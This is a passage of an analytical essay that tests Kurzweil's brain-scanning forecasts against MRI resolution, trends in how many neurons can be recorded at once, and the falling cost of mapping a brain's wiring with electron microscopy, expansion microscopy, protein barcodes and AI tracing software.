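Lüsebrink and colleagues calculated that their 0.25 mm voxels would need 4,096 times the scan time of 1 mm voxels to match their noise level. They used a strong magnet, accepted a noisier image and averaged eight scans of about an hour each, made over three months. This is why their voxels are smaller than those from the much more powerful scanner in 2024, which scanned for about five minutes.

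A stronger magnet produces more signal from the same water. Boulant and colleagues compared scanners of three strengths, scanning for 4 minutes and 17 seconds on each and aiming for similar contrast. The slices were 1 mm thick, and the pixels were 0.5 mm wide at 3 teslas, 0.325 mm at 7 and 0.2 mm at 11.7. The strongest magnet, with almost four times the field of the weakest, therefore made the voxels 6.25 times smaller, or 2.6 doublings. Matching its images at 3 teslas would take about 6.25² times as long, or 2.8 hours. CEA's *world premiere living brain imaged with unrivaled clarity*, an announcement from the French atomic energy commission, which built the magnet, similarly says that a hospital scanner would take "hours".

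But stronger magnets take a long time to develop. CEA launched the 11.7-tesla project in 2001, and the team first scanned living people in 2023. The magnet weighs 132 tons and sits in 7,000 litres of liquid helium at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero. *MRI with ultrahigh field strength and high-performance gradients* reports that engineers consider fields of up to 20 teslas feasible. If the pattern in the three-scanner comparison held, a 20-tesla scanner would make voxels two or three times smaller, or fewer than two more doublings.

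Researchers have also improved resolution without a stronger magnet. Feinberg and colleagues redesigned the coils of a 7-tesla scanner to encode position faster and pick up about 30% more signal, relative to noise, in the brain's outer layer. Their 0.35 mm voxels have about one-twelfth the volume of the 0.8 mm voxels that had been standard for high-resolution fMRI. More progress of this kind is likely, but it's hard to see how it could make up for a factor of a trillion.

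Living people also move. According to Lüsebrink and colleagues, each heartbeat shifts the head by about 0.15 mm and each breath by about 0.35 mm, which would be 15 and 35 voxels at the resolution Kurzweil's trend predicts. They tracked their volunteer with a camera and a marker attached to his teeth, and adjusted the scanner as he moved. The camera could detect movements as small as 10 micrometres, a whole voxel at the predicted resolution, but this method can't correct for blood vessels pulsing inside the brain. Motion spoiled about two-thirds of Boulant and colleagues' high-resolution scans.

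### Blood flow is an indirect signal

A sharper fMRI scan still measures brain activity through blood flow. CEA's *A New Milestone for ISEULT* (2026) notes that changes in blood flow alter only a small percentage of the signal and reflect brain activity indirectly. Kurzweil had already written in 2005 that, by general agreement, blood flow follows activity at the synapses rather than the neurons' spikes, and that various metabolic processes complicate the connection.

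Blood also drains from the depths of the cortex towards large veins at the surface, so part of the signal appears downstream of the neurons that caused it. Knudsen and colleagues showed people a flashing checkerboard, which should strongly activate the middle layer of the visual cortex, where signals from the eyes arrive. With 0.8 mm voxels at 7 teslas, the measured activity misleadingly rose towards the surface instead of peaking in that layer. The higher resolution of 0.35 mm voxels at 10.5 teslas revealed a peak in the correct layer in all four participants.

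*Functional Imaging of Hippocampal Layers Using VASO and BOLD* (Häkkinen, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual fMRI signal, based on blood oxygen, with one based on blood volume. In one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the oxygen signal was skewed towards the inner layers, in line with how the veins drain. Even 0.35 mm voxels contain up to about 2,000 neurons each, so the scan can't show which of them fired.

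Resolution in time has hardly improved. In 2005, Kurzweil put it at about one second for the latest fMRI, or a tenth of a second for a thin slice. Obriot and colleagues took 2.12 seconds to scan the brain once. Lazarova, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *Functional MRI of the Human Hippocampus at 10.5T*, took 5.28 seconds per image to get 0.5 mm voxels deep in the brain, and needed 50 minutes of data from each person. They traded speed for detail, but a faster scan would not reveal individual spikes either, because the blood takes seconds to respond to neural activity.

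### Kurzweil's nanobots

Kurzweil called MRI scans too crude, in both space and time, for reverse engineering the brain. He compared them to magnetic sensors placed around a computer, which might show which circuit board is busy while the computer updates a database, but not how the update works. Engineers find that out by attaching probes to exact points in the circuit, and Kurzweil wanted nanobots to do the same in the brain.

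Kurzweil's plan was to send billions of robots, each no more than 7 to 8 micrometres wide, through the brain's capillaries. They would record nearby neurons and connections and send the data wirelessly to each other and to outside computers. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell widths of a capillary, so he calculated that a robot would need to reach only about 50 micrometres.

"Billions" is about the right number. If each robot covers a sphere with a radius of 50 micrometres, or roughly 0.0005 cubic millimetres, a 1.2-litre brain would need at least 2.3 billion robots. Each would cover about 37 neurons.

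One difficulty is the blood-brain barrier, a tightly sealed capillary lining that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A robot would have to be 20 nanometres wide or less to slip through, which Kurzweil thought would leave too little room for useful equipment. He suggested several alternatives:

- The robot stays in the capillary and pushes an arm less than 20 nanometres wide through the barrier.
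- It stays in the capillary and scans the surrounding tissue with light, using a miniature version of the University of Pennsylvania camera.
- It breaks through the barrier, repairs the hole and travels between the cells.
- Doctors open the barrier temporarily with drugs, or inject the robots directly into the brain.

Kurzweil called it conservative to expect the necessary technology during the 2020s. He based the date on the falling cost of computing and the shrinking size of electronic and mechanical devices, and argued that the required abilities already existed in an early form. But those trends don't measure how well a robot can move, power itself or record neurons inside a brain. The camera option also relied on a version nobody had built. The nanobot forecast therefore has even less data behind it than the MRI forecast, although Kurzweil's plan for scanning living brains depends more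 on nanobots.

### Linden's objections

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known case against this timetable in *The Singularity is Far* (2011). He accepted that scanners and computers were improving exponentially and that the mind resides in the nervous system, but he objected to the nanobots and to what Kurzweil expected researchers to learn from them.

The gaps between brain cells are minuscule and contain proteins and sugars that carry signals. A robot 7 micrometres wide would be about half as wide as a neuron's cell body. Linden compared it to a Volkswagen Beetle crossing a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables running through the gaps. He doubted that it could get through without leaving "a trail of destruction in its wake". The robot would also need a power source, and would have to evade the immune cells that attack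 foreign objects in the brain and avoid disturbing the activity it was meant to measure.

The 2005 book partly answers Linden's car park comparison, because a robot that stays in the capillary and uses an arm or a camera doesn't have to travel between cells. The comparison is still a strong objection to robots that do. Every version of the plan needs power and has to avoid disturbing the brain, and an arm that pokes through the barrier might still attract immune cells. Linden didn't consider the plan impossible in principle, but he thought the problems were too large to solve by the 2020s.

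His other objection, which would apply even if the robots worked, was that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight". He said that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but understanding was growing only linearly. His examples were the human genome, which didn't reveal how a fertilised egg becomes a baby, and the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain but had produced few sudden breakthroughs. He credited most important recent discoveries in genetics to slow, small-scale research rather than to huge datasets.

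These examples show that a large dataset doesn't automatically bring understanding, but not that understanding grows linearly. Linden had no way of measuring understanding, and a dataset can be useful for decades before anyone has the right idea about it. But Kurzweil had the burden of proof, because his predicted date required understanding to keep up with the data, and he hadn't measured understanding either.

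Linden's doubts about the timetable look justified so far. In December 2026, with three years of the decade left, nanobots that can scan a brain are still a proposal. The teams with the sharpest images of living human brains are working on stronger magnets, better coils and ways to correct for movement. Observing single neurons as they fire still requires placing an electrode or a microscope close to them, which in people means surgery.

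## Counts of neurons recorded at once

Since the 1950s, the number of single neurons that researchers can record at once has grown roughly exponentially. This trend is better evidence about progress in scanning living brains than Kurzweil's resolution chart, because it counts the cells that researchers want to observe and because several people have refitted it to newer data. The growth has been much slower than the annual doubling Kurzweil expected of scanners.

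### Stevenson and Kording's trend

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published a survey of 56 studies from about five decades. They plotted the largest number of neurons recorded simultaneously in each era, as Musacchio recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, log₂ *N* = *a* + *t*/*T*, where *N* is the number of neurons, *t* the year and *T* the doubling time. The best-fitting doubling time was 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

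Stevenson and Kording calculated that if this trend continued, physiologists would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, by 2026. That happened slightly early. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) describes recordings of about 1,000 cells as almost routine in many species and brain areas.

Kording, who had helped to find the trend, said in an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by Caltech KNI that everyone in neuroscience wanted to see the law die, because at that pace we would "all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain". The record for electrodes was then about 500 neurons. DARPA, the American defence research agency, was launching a programme to break the trend, which aimed to record a million neurons within four years using a wireless device suitable for people. Zanichelli and colleagues put the limit for electrodes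 in 2025 at several thousand neurons, still far below that goal.

### Whether growth has sped up

Stevenson has continued to collect data. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which covers only electrical recordings, still gives a doubling time of about seven years. But Stevenson had shortened his estimate to six years by 2021, according to Patrick Mineault's blog xcorr.

That year, Mineault refitted the trend using a larger dataset from *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021). He got a doubling time of 4.5 years for electrodes.

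Much of the difference comes from the fitting method. The usual straight-line fit gives a factor-of-two error the same penalty whether a study recorded 10 neurons or 1,000. Mineault used Poisson regression, which assumes that counts typically differ from their expected value by about the square root of that value. That is 32% for an expected count of 10 and 3% for 1,000, so the curve has to pass close to the largest recordings, most of which are recent. If growth has sped up, this method will give a shorter doubling time than the straight-line fit.

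Mineault then fitted a model in which the doubling time could change. It fit the data better and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the model is right. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions.

A cruder estimate is consistent with Stevenson's range. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. If that was a tenfold increase, the count doubled 3.3 times in 17 years, or once every 5.1 years. Doubling every 7.4 years, as in the original trend, would have produced only a fivefold increase.

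Urai and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the original prediction had been "borne out", and Meshulam and Bialek thought the pace over the last decade was essentially unchanged. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because fivefold and tenfold growth are hard to tell apart on a logarithmic chart that runs from one neuron to thousands. In a February 2026 review, Musacchio also concludes that the prediction has largely held, but he reproduces Urai and colleagues' chart instead of fitting newer data, so the evidence for acceleration still depends mostly on the fits from 2021.

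### How electrodes count neurons

An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and each neuron usually shows up on several electrodes. Software has to work out which spikes came from which cell, a step called spike sorting. This is possible because a neuron's spikes all have nearly the same shape. Meshulam and Bialek write the voltage on an electrode as a sum of these shapes:

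*v*(*t*) = Σₐ Σᵢ *T*ₐ(*t* − *t*ₐᵢ) + noise

Here *T*ₐ is the shape of neuron *a*'s spike at that electrode, and *t*ₐᵢ is the time of its *i*th spike. The software finds large voltage spikes, groups them by shape, and uses the average shape of each group to search for more. One check is whether any group contains spikes less than about a millisecond apart. A neuron can't fire twice that quickly, so such a group must mix signals from different neurons.

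The number of neurons counted in an electrode recording depends partly on the software. Urai and colleagues note that laboratories haven't agreed on how to sort spikes, and that sorting favours cells with large or frequent spikes. An electrode can sit next to a neuron that is never counted because it stays silent throughout the experiment.

Much of the recent growth came from Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds or thousands of electrodes and built-in electronics. The number of electrodes overstates how many a probe can record from at once. One version has 960 electrodes but only 384 recording channels (Chen and Pesaran, 2021, *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*), so experimenters have to choose which electrodes to use.

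### Why imaging needs its own curve

Calcium imaging, which films genetically altered neurons as they glow, can record many more cells. The glow changes with the calcium level inside a neuron, which rises after the neuron spikes. Software corrects for brain movement and groups the pixels that belong to each cell.

The largest recordings use light beads microscopy, which sends laser pulses to different depths almost simultaneously. Chen and Pesaran describe an experiment that recorded about a million neurons in a block of mouse brain measuring 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres. That is about a tenth of the neurons in the mouse's cortex, according to Urai and colleagues, and 1.4% of the neurons in its whole brain if the total is 70 million.

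The microscope imaged each neuron only about twice a second. The calcium signal from a spike lasts about 100 milliseconds, so a neuron could fire and its glow fade between two images. A faster microscope would help, but it still couldn't give the exact time of each spike, because the calcium signal is too slow.

Recording speed matters for some of the things neuroscientists most want to study. When an animal rests, neurons in its hippocampus sometimes replay the sequence in which they fired during an earlier experience, forwards or backwards. Urai and colleagues explain that to detect this, researchers have to know the relative timing of many neurons' firing to within tens of milliseconds. Recording 100 neurons with electrodes could therefore detect a replay that imaging a million neurons twice a second would miss.

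For this reason, the MIT Technology Review article didn't count a 2013 recording of about 100,000 zebrafish neurons as breaking Stevenson and Kording's trend. A plot of the largest recording in each year, regardless of method, would jump when calcium imaging overtook electrodes, and it would look as though researchers had suddenly become much better at recording spikes.

Mineault fitted the imaging counts separately and got a doubling time of just under two years. Of these trends, this one comes closest to Kurzweil's annual doubling, but it's also the least certain. Imaging counts vary so much between studies that the Poisson model didn't work, so Mineault had to switch to a model that allows more scatter and set one of its parameters by hand. He warned that the result could "swing wildly" with more data.

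Voltage imaging could eventually merge the two curves. It uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, so a fast enough camera can detect individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a recording of more than 300 spiking neurons in the mouse cortex, at 400 images a second for over 20 minutes. In larval zebrafish, voltage imaging has reached tens of thousands of neurons at nearly the necessary speed, though only for short periods. Kurzweil's argument that a new method takes over as an old one slows down is more convincing here than for fMRI and electron microscopy, because voltage imaging measures the same thing as electrodes.

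### Two growth rates from the same project

One way to compare electrodes with imaging is to multiply the number of neurons recorded by how often the instrument samples each one. Zanichelli and colleagues plot this as a rough measure of bandwidth, counting at most 200 samples per second for each neuron. A million neurons sampled twice a second give 2 million samples per second, the same as 10,000 neurons sampled 200 times a second. The cap undervalues electrodes, which can time spikes to the millisecond.

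Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that bandwidth has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. That is 6.6 doublings in 17 years, or one every 2.6 years. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, reports that data acquisition capabilities have grown "roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s". That is 2.3 doublings per decade, or one every 4.3 years.

Both figures can be right if growth sped up. Fivefold growth per decade from 1980 to 2025 would multiply bandwidth by about 1,400. If a factor of 100 of that growth came after 2008, the remaining factor of 14 came in the 28 years before, with a doubling time of 7.4 years. This equals Stevenson and Kording's figure, but the exact match is a coincidence, since starting in 1985 would give 8.7 years. The calculation also assumes that "data acquisition capabilities" means bandwidth, which isn't clear from the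 summary.

The hundredfold gain also combines methods that improved at very different rates. Calcium imaging went from a few thousand neurons to about a million, while electrode recordings grew perhaps tenfold. The 2.6-year doubling time is unsuitable for forecasts that need the timing of every spike, because much of the growth came from imaging that is too slow to capture it.

### Extrapolating to a human brain

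A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If researchers can record the spikes of 10,000 neurons at once, a slightly high figure for electrodes, that number would have to grow 8.6 million times larger to cover the whole brain. It would have to double about 23 times (log₂ 8,600,000 ≈ 23).

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years for 23 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording's trend, rounded | 161 |
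| 5.6 years | Stevenson's refit, slowest | 129 |
| 4.5 years | Stevenson's refit, fastest, and Mineault's first fit | 104 |
| 3.6 years | Mineault's accelerating model, frozen at its 2021 pace | 83 |
| 2.6 years | Growth in bandwidth since 2008 | 60 |
| 1 year | Kurzweil's annual doubling | 23 |

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting number. Changing the doubling time moves the date from 2049 to late in the 22nd century, while starting with 5,000 neurons would add only one doubling. No fit to electrode data gives a doubling time close to the shortest one. If the number of neurons recorded with electrodes had doubled every year since 2008, starting from 300, it would have reached about 39 million by 2025.

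Mineault's accelerating model would shorten the wait further if the acceleration continued. It projects recordings of a million neurons by 2045, but a human brain has 86,000 times as many. He doubted that electrodes would record every cell in the brain within 25 years, but thought light-based methods might if their pace continued. If imaging started from a million neurons and doubled every two years, it would need 16.4 doublings, or 33 years, to cover a human brain.

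These calculations ignore physical limits, but electrodes clearly face one because they take up space. Each Neuropixels shank is 70 by 20 micrometres across and can pick out hundreds of neurons. At 500 neurons per shank, a human brain would need 172 million shanks. If each reached 10 millimetres into the tissue, they would take up 2.4 litres, twice the volume of the brain. Engineers would have to invent much thinner electrodes. Chen and Pesaran list wiring and heat as further limits.

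The obstacle to imaging is that brain tissue scatters light. The MIT Technology Review article describes a proposal by the physicist Michael Roukes to get around this with narrow silicon shanks, inserted into the brain, that emit and detect light. But these would displace tissue too, and regulators might not allow doctors to alter the genes of people's neurons to make them glow. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

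A mouse brain is a more realistic target. Urai and colleagues extrapolated that researchers might record a whole mouse brain, neuron by neuron, in two decades to a century. Going from 10,000 neurons to 70 million takes 12.8 doublings, which is 89 years at seven years per doubling and 57 to 72 years at Stevenson's revised rates. The two-decade estimate therefore depends on imaging, and on a way to see much deeper into the brain.

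### What a count leaves out

The trend follows the largest experiments, and most are much smaller. *Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings*, a 2024 review by Stringer and Pachitariu, describes recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons as "becoming routine", at a time when the records were in the hundreds of thousands or more. Large public datasets can also contain many more neurons than were recorded at once. One from the Allen Institute contains over 200,000 neurons, but they come from 81 mice. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single session captures a few thousand neurons at most, even with several probes in the same animal.

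Meshulam and Bialek warn that recordings of more neurons often sample them more sparsely. Recording 1,000 neurons scattered across a brain may reveal less about how a circuit works than recording nearly all of the 1,000 neurons in one small patch, because unrecorded neighbours could be causing the scattered neurons' activity.

Animals in the largest imaging experiments usually have their heads fixed under a microscope. They can run on a treadmill or a ball, often in virtual reality, but they can't explore or interact normally. When researchers mounted a microscope weighing less than 3 grams on the heads of freely moving mice, they could record only about 1,000 neurons at a time.

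Recordings are also short. In one worm study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers filmed about 150 neurons in each of about 60 freely moving animals for 16 minutes per animal. In a longer mouse experiment, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, across all species, recordings covered at most about a hundredth of the animal's life.

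Even a long recording of every neuron might not show which ones influence which. If two neurons fire together, the first could be driving the second, or a third could be driving both. To tell which, researchers have to intervene. In *C. elegans*, one team used light to activate individual neurons while filming the others, and measured the effects between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as the worm's wiring map suggested. Stevenson and Kording's curve tracks only the number of neurons recorded at once, so a passive recording of the same neurons would count equally.

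Whether anyone has recorded a whole brain depends on the definition. Urai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had already done so, neuron by neuron, in the worm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish and hydra, a small freshwater animal. None of these recordings meets Zanichelli and colleagues' standard of 90% coverage with individual spikes. The closest covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish brain and about half of the worm's neurons, typically at 1 to 30 images per second. For the worm, the low coverage matters more than the failure to record individual spikes, because few of its neurons spike.

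Musacchio likewise notes in a February 2026 review that no one has yet achieved straightforward whole-brain spike recording. The larval zebrafish may be the first vertebrate to have its whole brain recorded this way. Its brain is nearly transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. Voltage imaging records tens of thousands of neurons at once, so it is within a few doublings of covering the whole brain.

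## What it costs to map a brain's wiring

Kurzweil's argument lacks a price curve, and the nearest thing to one is the cost per neuron of mapping a nervous system's wiring. This cost has halved about every five years since the 1980s, much more slowly than it would have if price-performance had doubled every year. It could soon fall much faster, because most of the money pays people to correct mistakes made by software, and the software is improving quickly.

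### From a preserved brain to a wiring map

After preserving the brain, technicians usually stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell boundaries visible under an electron microscope.

The next step is slicing. One automated system cuts more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick, and collects them on a tape. This amounts to about 0.16 cubic millimetres of tissue a day. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculated that a single machine would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres. Wider blades should make slicing several times faster.

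Imaging is also slow. The fastest commercial electron microscopes scan tissue with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put their speed at up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but only 100 to 200 million over the long run, because the microscopes stop for repairs and sample changes. At 200 million voxels per second each, 20 of these microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain with 10-nanometre voxels.

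The software that traces the neurons has to be extremely accurate, because an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) crosses 50,000 slices per millimetre if the slices are 20 nanometres thick. Software that followed the axon correctly from one slice to the next 99.99% of the time would still make about five mistakes per millimetre. These mistakes either break one neuron into pieces or join two neurons together. Proofreaders look for them by inspecting the traced shapes and scrolling through the images.

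### The cost per neuron since 1986

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what several maps cost per neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, in 2025 dollars. The first map of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost fell about 165-fold over the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, halving every 5.3 years on average.

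If the cost had halved every year instead, mapping a neuron would now cost three millionths of a cent, and mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $2,600.

The 5.3-year figure is only approximate, because there are few maps to compare and their costs are hard to pin down:

| Map | Neurons | Total cost | Cost per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm, 1986 | about 300 | about $5 million | $16,500 |
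| Female fruit fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | over $40 million | over $287 |
| Larval zebrafish, proofreading unfinished | about 100,000 | over $10 million | about $100 |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | not published | unknown |

The zebrafish figure is the weakest. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, describes a project by Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google that filmed the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019. Dividing that by about 100,000 neurons gives $100 per neuron. But the total includes the filming, and the team was still proofreading the map when Schons wrote, so the $100 is an estimate for an unfinished map.

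Dorkenwald and colleagues have finished mapping a female fruit fly's brain. According to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*, the map took more than a decade and over $40 million, or at least $287 per neuron. If the cost curve ends with this map, the cost per neuron fell 57-fold in 38 years, halving every 6.5 years.

In September 2026, a team published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, it is the largest brain map so far. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the labour at 44 person-years but gives no price. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 32 minutes per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for proofreading a fly neuron.

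Labour has fallen faster than the total cost. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper, report that tracing a neuron by hand took an average of 11.2 hours in early reconstructions. A fall from 11.2 hours to 32 minutes in eight years is 21-fold, or a halving about every 22 months. This compares only two projects, which may not have counted the same tasks, but it suggests that the long-run average halving time of 5.3 years hides a recent acceleration, which came from better tracing software.

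### Why cost per neuron can mislead

The work of mapping a neuron varies widely between species, but the curve compares worm, fly and fish neurons as if each took the same amount. A proofreader may need 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, about 80 times as long as for a fly neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

The alternative is to compare the cost per cubic millimetre of brain. Collins and colleagues give the volume of a fruit fly's brain as 0.0175 cubic millimetres, so it has about 8 million neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with about 140,000 per cubic millimetre in a mouse brain.

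| | Fruit fly, 2024 map | Mouse, proofreading only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per neuron | $287 | $1,000 |
| Cost per cubic millimetre | $2.3 billion | $140 million |

A mouse brain therefore costs 3.5 times as much to map per neuron as a fly brain, but only a sixteenth as much per unit of volume. People who disagree about whether mouse maps are becoming affordable could each choose the measure that supports their view.

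Sources also disagree about brain volumes. Collins and colleagues' figures imply that a mouse brain is 28,571 times as large as a fly's. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a ratio of 10,000, and Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, gives about 6,500. If Payne's ratio is right, the fly map cost about $520 million per cubic millimetre, still nearly four times the mouse figure.

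The choice of unit makes less difference to the historical trend. A worm's nervous system has roughly a ten-millionth of the volume of a mouse brain, so the 1986 map cost about $100 billion per cubic millimetre. Between that map and the 2024 fly map, the cost per volume halved every 5 to 7 years, depending on which figure for the fly brain's volume is correct, and the cost per neuron halved every 6.5 years.

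The estimated cost of mapping a larger brain depends heavily on the unit used to extrapolate. At the fly map's price per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $20 billion. At its price per unit of volume, it would cost between $260 billion and $1.1 trillion. Wiring length may be a better guide to labour than either neuron count or volume, because proofreaders follow fibres. Balwit quotes an estimate that a mouse has over 10,000 times as much wiring as a fly.

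### What a mouse brain would cost

The most influential estimate comes from Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a complete mouse map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years and estimates that proofreading it with 2023 technology would take about 100,000 person-years. As a rough check, the male fly map took 44 person-years to proofread. Multiplying that by 10,000 for the mouse's extra wiring gives 440,000, about four times Wellcome's figure, so Wellcome doesn't seem to have exaggerated the work.

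Schons and Payne estimate that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with about 20 electron microscopes running for five years. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer would cost another $800 million, and proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The total is $8 billion to $22 billion, though Balwit gives this total as $10 billion.

The imaging figure may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues write that an advanced electron microscope can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. At those rates, running twenty microscopes for four years, or about 700,000 hours in total, would cost $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion. A large facility that runs its microscopes day and night should pay less per hour than a small laboratory, but nobody has run one at this scale. The New York Times (2025) reported that a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries to map with current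 methods.

Gregory Jefferis, the neuroscientist who led the Wellcome report, has a stake in large mapping projects. His group co-led the male fly map, and his institute has applied for public money to buy Britain's first multibeam electron microscope, according to UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. This gives him a reason to argue that a mouse map is worth having, but not to overstate its cost.

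Payne founded E11 Bio, a nonprofit that is developing a cheaper method and looking for partners. He writes that proofreading, the step this method is meant to eliminate, accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a mouse map. The figures he adapted from Wellcome support that share only at the top of the range, where proofreading costs $21 billion. At $7 billion, it makes up about 87% of the total. Everything else costs about $1 billion in both cases, so even if proofreading were free, a mouse map would cost about ten times the $100 million that E11 Bio is aiming for.

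Balwit, in a favourable profile of E11 Bio, also attributes about 95% of the fruit fly map's cost to proofreading. This is hard to reconcile with the labour figures. At half an hour per neuron, proofreading the 2024 map would have taken about 70,000 hours. If that proofreading cost $38 million, each hour cost almost $550, but Zanichelli and colleagues say outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour. The $38 million probably also paid for scientists to develop software and identify cell types. If so, the next fly map should be much cheaper. Schons expects one to cost a few hundred thousand dollars once software does most of the proofreading.

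### Swelling the tissue

E11 Bio's method starts with expansion microscopy. Technicians soak a slice of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, break down the structures that hold the tissue together, and add water to make it swell. An ordinary light microscope can't separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, but after the tissue expands 16-fold, it can separate points that were originally about 16 nanometres apart.

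Collins and colleagues list suitable light microscopes at $104,000 to $300,000, compared with about $4 million for a multibeam electron microscope. Payne expects imaging with light microscopes to cost a tenth as much for similar resolution and speed. Light microscopy also lets researchers stain the tissue for specific proteins, such as those that show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Electron microscopes produce only greyscale images, which reveal little of this chemistry.

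The drawback is that expanding tissue 24-fold in each direction increases the volume to be imaged 13,824-fold. One fast light microscope images a cubic millimetre in 17.6 minutes, but it would need 169 days to image a cubic millimetre of brain that had been expanded this much.

With a better microscope, tissue may need less expansion. Collins and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who imaged tissue with a thin sheet of light, then dissolved the imaged layer with ultraviolet light to expose the next one. Collins and colleagues calculated that $100 million worth of these microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five days with 4.5-fold expansion. $100 million worth of the fastest electron microscopes would take 0.69 years. That estimate for electron microscopes seems to assume that they never stop. At the 65% uptime their builders expected, they would take about a year.

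These calculations are for combinations of equipment that nobody had yet tried. The best demonstration they cite used a slower microscope and took 6.5 hours to image 0.00095 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain, about 1/500,000 of its volume. The researchers could trace the neurons in it about as accurately as in electron microscope images. But expanded brains are too large to image whole, and there was no reliable way to cut them without losing tissue. Collins and colleagues declared no competing interests, although Payne lists Huffman, the second author, among E11 Bio's team.

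### Giving each neuron a barcode

Expansion alone doesn't remove the need for proofreading, so E11 Bio adds protein barcodes. Harmless viruses carry genes for small protein tags into a living animal's brain. Each neuron receives a random selection of the genes and makes the corresponding tags. After the animal's death, researchers wash the tissue with a few dyes at a time, which stick to particular tags, and photograph it after each wash. If axon fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same tags, they probably belong to the same neuron, and the software can join them without following the axon through the gap.

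With *n* tags, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes. E11 Bio's pilot study in a mouse used 18 tags, which gives 262,144 barcodes. If all of them were equally common, each would belong to about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Fragments from opposite ends of the brain are easy to tell apart even if they share a barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they form a synapse with.

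Getting the tags into the neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a recent virus injected into the bloodstream reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. The tags must also spread evenly through each neuron, since a distant branch with fewer tags than the cell body could appear to have a different barcode. Each extra round of dyeing and photographing adds imaging time.

In December 2024, Payne predicted a complete map of the mouse brain within five years and a 100-fold reduction in cost. E11 Bio planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, a doubling about every 3.6 months. Balwit wrote that nobody yet knew how much labour the barcodes would save.

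Payne also suggested that, once the microscopes and development were paid for, further mouse maps might cost tens of millions of dollars, or even just $10 million. He cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone for the first figure and the biotechnologist Sam Rodriques for the second. The title of Rodriques's article makes his estimate conditional on eliminating proofreading. Neither source is a disinterested outsider, since Rodriques's laboratory collaborated on the pilot study and Marblestone commented on drafts of the roadmap. Ed Boyden, who helped invent expansion microscopy, also commented on the drafts.

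### Better tracing by AI

Better tracing software can also reduce proofreading. In 2025, Google researchers presented PATHFINDER, a system that generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions then scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. The system rejects joins that would create implausible shapes, so people don't have to check them.

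According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Google's team reported that PATHFINDER lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. They caution that the result comes from high-quality images made with one type of microscope and that other researchers still have to confirm it on different data. Michał Januszewski, the lead author, also works on Google's brain maps, so he is an expert on the problem and has an interest in the tool's success.

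Evidence from another system, RoboEM, supports this. As Collins and colleagues describe, RoboEM corrects tracing errors automatically. Its developers estimated that the computing cost 400 times less than paying people to do the same work equally well.

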